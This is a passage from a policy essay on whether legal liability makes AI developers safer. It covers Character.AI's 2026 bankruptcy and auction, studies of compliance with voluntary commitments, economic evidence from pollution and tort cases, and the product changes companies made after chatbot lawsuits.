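Character.AI, the company behind the app in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million of debt. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The operational problems were probably the largest. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million.

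Families who sued Character.AI early may have done better than those who sue later. The company agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement*. The Google agreement was a 2024 deal in which Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Much of the money reportedly went to buying out Character.AI's investors, months after Sewell Setzer's death and before his mother sued. A compulsory reserve would have kept some of it for injured users.

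Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims usually become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after the secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early court papers about how the lawsuits would be treated.

Character.ai's bankruptcy auction left little for its creditors to share. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists winning bids of just over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence. Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Suppose $45 million reached the unsecured creditors, and the company owed $50 million to suppliers and other businesses and $100 million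 to injured users. Each creditor would get 30 cents on the dollar. Injured users could also claim on any liability insurance the company had, or sue someone with more money, as Garcia did when she named Google as a defendant.

The people the company injured probably can't pursue the new owner. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract that the eventual winner signed before the auction. That contract required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. Such terms can help creditors as a group, because a buyer that had to pay old claims would bid less. But they also let a business continue while the people it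 injured go largely unpaid.

The company's promises may not survive the sale either. Rijo reports that under the same contract, Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators will lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer does not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that. Forty-two state attorneys general want the court to hold the buyer to Character.AI's original privacy commitments. The company replies that no under-18s' accounts will transfer and that the buyer is "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. A judge is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The buyer's commitment to those standards will remain a voluntary safety claim unless the court includes it in its order.

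## Checking whether liability changes what companies do

The calculations in the earlier sections assume that companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. Economists have tested that assumption in other industries, with mixed results. Lawsuits against AI developers are too recent for a proper test. But researchers have scored how well the companies kept their promises when breaking them cost almost nothing, which provides a baseline.

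### Promises without penalties

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models. They answered the questions for all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

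Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 23%. The figures differ because Palantir gets a zero in their text but full marks in their detailed scores. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of the companies got the points without making any models that generate images or audio.

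The scores cover what companies had published by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights carefully but published nothing about it scored zero. The study also doesn't compare companies' conduct before and after they signed, so it can't show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but might have done so without a pledge because customers would want to know them.

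Researchers found similar gaps in later promises. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not published the safety framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every good practice its rivals already follow would still score only 54%. These grades measure the quality of the promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that the wording is often too vague to tell whether companies keep them.

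The White House scores are a useful baseline because they come almost entirely from before the lawsuits. Megan Garcia did not sue Character.AI until October 2024. But if someone repeated the scoring in 2027 and found higher scores, liability would be only one possible explanation, because California, New York and the EU have made some of the same disclosures compulsory.

### Parent companies and small firms

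The clearest evidence that liability affects conduct comes from pollution. In *Bestfoods*, a Superfund case, the Supreme Court limited when a parent company has to pay for its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling gave new protection to parents of subsidiaries in regions where lower courts had made parents pay more readily, and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries in those regions with subsidiaries elsewhere, before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection. These subsidiaries had spent less on controlling pollution and had not increased production. A 2018 draft by Akey and Appel found no sign that companies had moved polluting work from one plant to another.

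This finding applies fairly well to a developer that puts its riskiest models in a subsidiary. The second week of testing resembles pollution control, since it costs the company money and mainly protects strangers. But economists could detect a change as small as 5% because American plants have to report their toxic emissions every year, and no developer has to publish a comparable figure for testing.

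*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied a more drastic response, in which companies leave dangerous work to small firms. Some workplace hazards cause disease decades later, and a company can avoid paying for them if the small firm that did the work is insolvent or gone when the victims sue. Using data on small firms that entered the American economy between 1967 and 1980, the paper linked the tougher liability rules of the early 1970s to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors. New federal workplace safety and environmental rules took effect in the same years, so liability may not explain all of the change. In AI, a small firm can't afford to train a frontier model, but it can take on risky work by running an agent built on another company's model.

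### DuPont's decision

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses internal documents to reconstruct one decision by DuPont, which made Teflon with a toxic chemical called PFOA. In 1984, DuPont executives learned that PFOA had reached the drinking water of communities near a West Virginia plant. They considered an incinerator that would have reduced the emissions. It would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total in 1984 dollars. They decided against it, and the company doubled production. By a deliberately low estimate, the pollution did $369 million of harm to local people's health.

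DuPont paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, most of it in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, those payments were worth about $100 million when the company made its decision. The incinerator would therefore have saved DuPont money only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%.

Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put the chance lower, because the victims needed several strokes of luck. For example, their lawyer normally defended chemical companies, and West Virginia had just started to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. If four independent events each have a 50% chance, all four will happen only 6% of the time. That illustration probably exaggerates the luck, since some of the events made the payout larger rather than making it possible. The case also covers only one company, which the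 researchers chose because its good reputation made it an unlikely offender.

Delay weakens liability in the hospital example too. Suppose the developer is certain to pay under strict liability and discounts future costs at 10% a year. Skipping the second week adds $24 million to its expected damages. If it would pay five years later, those damages are worth about $15 million today, still three times what it saves. Skipping the week would be profitable only if the developer expected a delay of at least 17 years. Hospitals would notice missing records immediately, so they are unlikely to wait that long. Harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, could be closer to DuPont's case. Shapira and Zingales would redesign the rules on prejudgment interest, which a losing defendant owes for the period before the verdict. Interest at 10% from the day the developer stopped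 testing would cancel the benefit of delay.

The case also supports Ramakrishnan's fear that companies will avoid looking for dangers. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". That year the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies a partial amnesty if they reported risks they had kept to themselves. The agency received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

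### Tort reform and accidental deaths

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) found that American state laws limiting damages or otherwise restricting liability were associated, overall, with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths from 1981 to 2000. If liability makes companies more careful, these laws should have led to more accidents. The study compared death rates across states, leaving out car accidents and adjusting for income, age, alcohol consumption and other differences. Rubin and Shepherd's explanation is that liability raises the price of things that prevent accidental deaths, such as medicines and emergency care, so restricting it makes these cheaper and easier to get.

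The result is fragile, because the effect of product liability reform almost vanished when Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend. The only clearly significant association left was between more deaths and state rules that let defendants deduct whatever the victim's insurance had paid. Their study of car accidents, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), found that the reforms led to about 7,500 more deaths overall.

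How a state divides liability among defendants may matter, as well as the total amount. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states limited the rule that lets a victim collect everything from one of several defendants. They think the change may have made potential defendants more careful, perhaps because a company can no longer count on a richer defendant to pay its share.

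Not much of this transfers to frontier AI. Death rates record common accidents, and twenty years of data might not include a single catastrophe of the kind developers worry about. Comparing states is also difficult when a developer releases the same model in all of them. Rubin and Shepherd mention a similar difficulty with drugs, because companies set drug prices nationally. But their explanation does apply to some uses of AI. If liability raised the price of a model that spots cancer, some patients would go without it.

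### When companies already have reasons to be careful

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that liability often adds little to safety because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set standards for them. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found that liability had not measurably improved the safety of any of them. Liability is also an expensive way to compensate victims, since the legal costs exceed what they receive.

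The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a handful of studies could not support such a sweeping conclusion. They also argued that markets and regulators depend partly on information that lawsuits uncover. In their view, injured people should be able to hold the company to account even if this deters nobody.

Research on car recalls gives some support to their point about information. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found that private lawsuits play a substantive part in recalls, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*. The centre campaigns against limits on lawsuits, but it also acknowledges that confidential settlements can keep safety information hidden. Evidence about recalls shows how lawsuits expose existing faults, but it can't show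 how many faults carmakers avoided because they feared a lawsuit.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker in the hospital example, by their own reasoning. They consider the case for liability stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Regulation is also weak, since neither California nor New York requires a minimum amount of testing. The argument is more persuasive for consumer chatbots, because newspapers report the deaths and parents can cancel a subscription.

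### Effects on innovation

Developers often warn that liability will slow innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted seven years on average, defendants became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Other companies in that category also slowed down, but by less. The decline didn't spread to other types of device, companies kept filing patents, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

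The slowdown in devices was real but limited, and it improved safety somewhat. A similar slowdown may hurt AI developers more, because seven years covers several generations of models.

An earlier study by Galasso and Luo (2019), *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, is more worrying. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. Large suppliers, which earned very little from implants, began to leave the market. Patents for other kinds of implant fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

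Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again. A developer whose model powers a small company's hospital agent would be in DuPont's position if the small company couldn't pay damages. If hospitals brought in 1% of the developer's revenue and most of its legal risk, the developer might find it cheaper to stop serving them than to test more. Withdrawing would protect the ten hospitals' records, but every other hospital would lose the agent too. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont sold a raw material and had no part in designing the implants, whereas a developer trains the behaviour that causes the harm and can often correct it.

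Leaving a market doesn't end liability for past sales. Cessna stopped making piston-engine aircraft in 1986 and was still spending $20 million a year on product liability in 1993, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994).

In other settings, higher liability has coincided with more innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large American companies in the 1980s, in which those with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In their own earlier work, they found that patents for medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to buy safer equipment.

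### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

OpenAI and Character.AI have both changed their products soon after families sued them, but they were usually under other pressure at the time.

| Lawsuit | What the company did | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, October 2024 | Character.AI announced changes to its models for under-18s the same week | Press coverage of Sewell Setzer's death |
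| Two Texas families, 9 December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers on 12 December and promised parental controls | The Texas attorney general opened an investigation on 12 December |
| *Raine*, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September and launched them on 29 September | A letter from 44 attorneys general on 25 August and a federal inquiry in September |
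| More families against Character.AI, September 2025 | Character.AI announced on 29 October that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | The same federal inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots, and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |
| Seven suits against OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 | OpenAI said few people still used the model, and it had first tried to withdraw it in early August 2025, before *Raine* |

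The short gaps between lawsuits and safety announcements don't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued, but training one takes longer than that, so the work must have started before the suit. *Garcia* may have prompted it, or the company may have planned it anyway and brought the announcement forward.

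Meta is a rough comparison because it was not facing a case like *Raine*, although states were already suing it over its social media apps. In August 2025, Reuters published internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, in late August, Meta began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or flirt with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Bad publicity and political pressure can evidently produce similar changes without a wrongful-death suit.

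Character.AI's ban is the best candidate for an effect of liability, because the company gave up customers by imposing it and did so five months after Judge Conway let *Garcia* go ahead. But the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision, and it may have expected legislators to require the ban anyway.

All of these changes affect features customers can see. They don't show whether OpenAI now spends longer on safety testing, which the Raines accuse it of rushing.

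### Signs to watch

Evidence on whether liability makes frontier models safer will have to come from what companies do before anything goes wrong, because counting disasters is impractical. Even with the high risks in the hospital example, a researcher would need about 600 releases after two weeks of testing and another 600 after one week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 14% risk and a 20% risk.

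**Testing budgets** are the most direct sign of whether liability is working. If it is, developers should spend more on testing and on fixing the problems they find, especially for models that could hurt people who aren't customers. Spending alone could mislead if the developer chooses easy tests. Regulators could also ask how many days outside testers had with each model and whether their findings ever delayed a release.

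**Insurance terms** show what a precaution is worth to someone with money at stake. In the hospital example, premiums differed by $24 million. If insurers charge careful and careless developers the same, they either can't tell them apart or don't expect the difference in care to affect what they pay out. More exclusions for AI would show that insurers take the legal risk seriously, but would also leave victims with less money to collect.

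**The wording of frameworks** is the easiest thing to check. Someone could count the promises in each version that contain a number or name a specific test. If those promises start to disappear after a court uses one against a developer, liability is probably discouraging companies from making them, though competition could have the same effect. OpenAI has two frameworks, one legal and one voluntary. If specific promises disappeared only from the legal one, competition would be an unlikely cause, because OpenAI faces the same rivals in both cases.

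**Incident disclosure** is harder to interpret, because a fall in reports could mean fewer incidents or more secrecy. Comparing what a company publishes with what investigators find is more useful, and California's suit against OpenAI allows a rough comparison. A rise in the share of incidents that developers publish would be a good sign, but the risk of lawsuits gives them a reason not to publish. Galasso and Luo studied reports that the Food and Drug Administration had kept out of its public database for twenty years and found that public information about device failures significantly affects the likelihood of lawsuits.

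**Settlements** will probably end most of the chatbot cases. A large settlement suggests that the company feared losing, but it can influence other developers only if they hear about it. Character.AI's settlement terms are secret. Shapira and Zingales propose taxing secret settlements, which would give both sides a reason to publish the terms. The most encouraging settlement would commit a developer to a fixed period of outside testing and let someone check that the testing happened. If a developer pays in secret and new plaintiffs then sue over the same fault in its next model, it is treating the payments as a cost of doing business.
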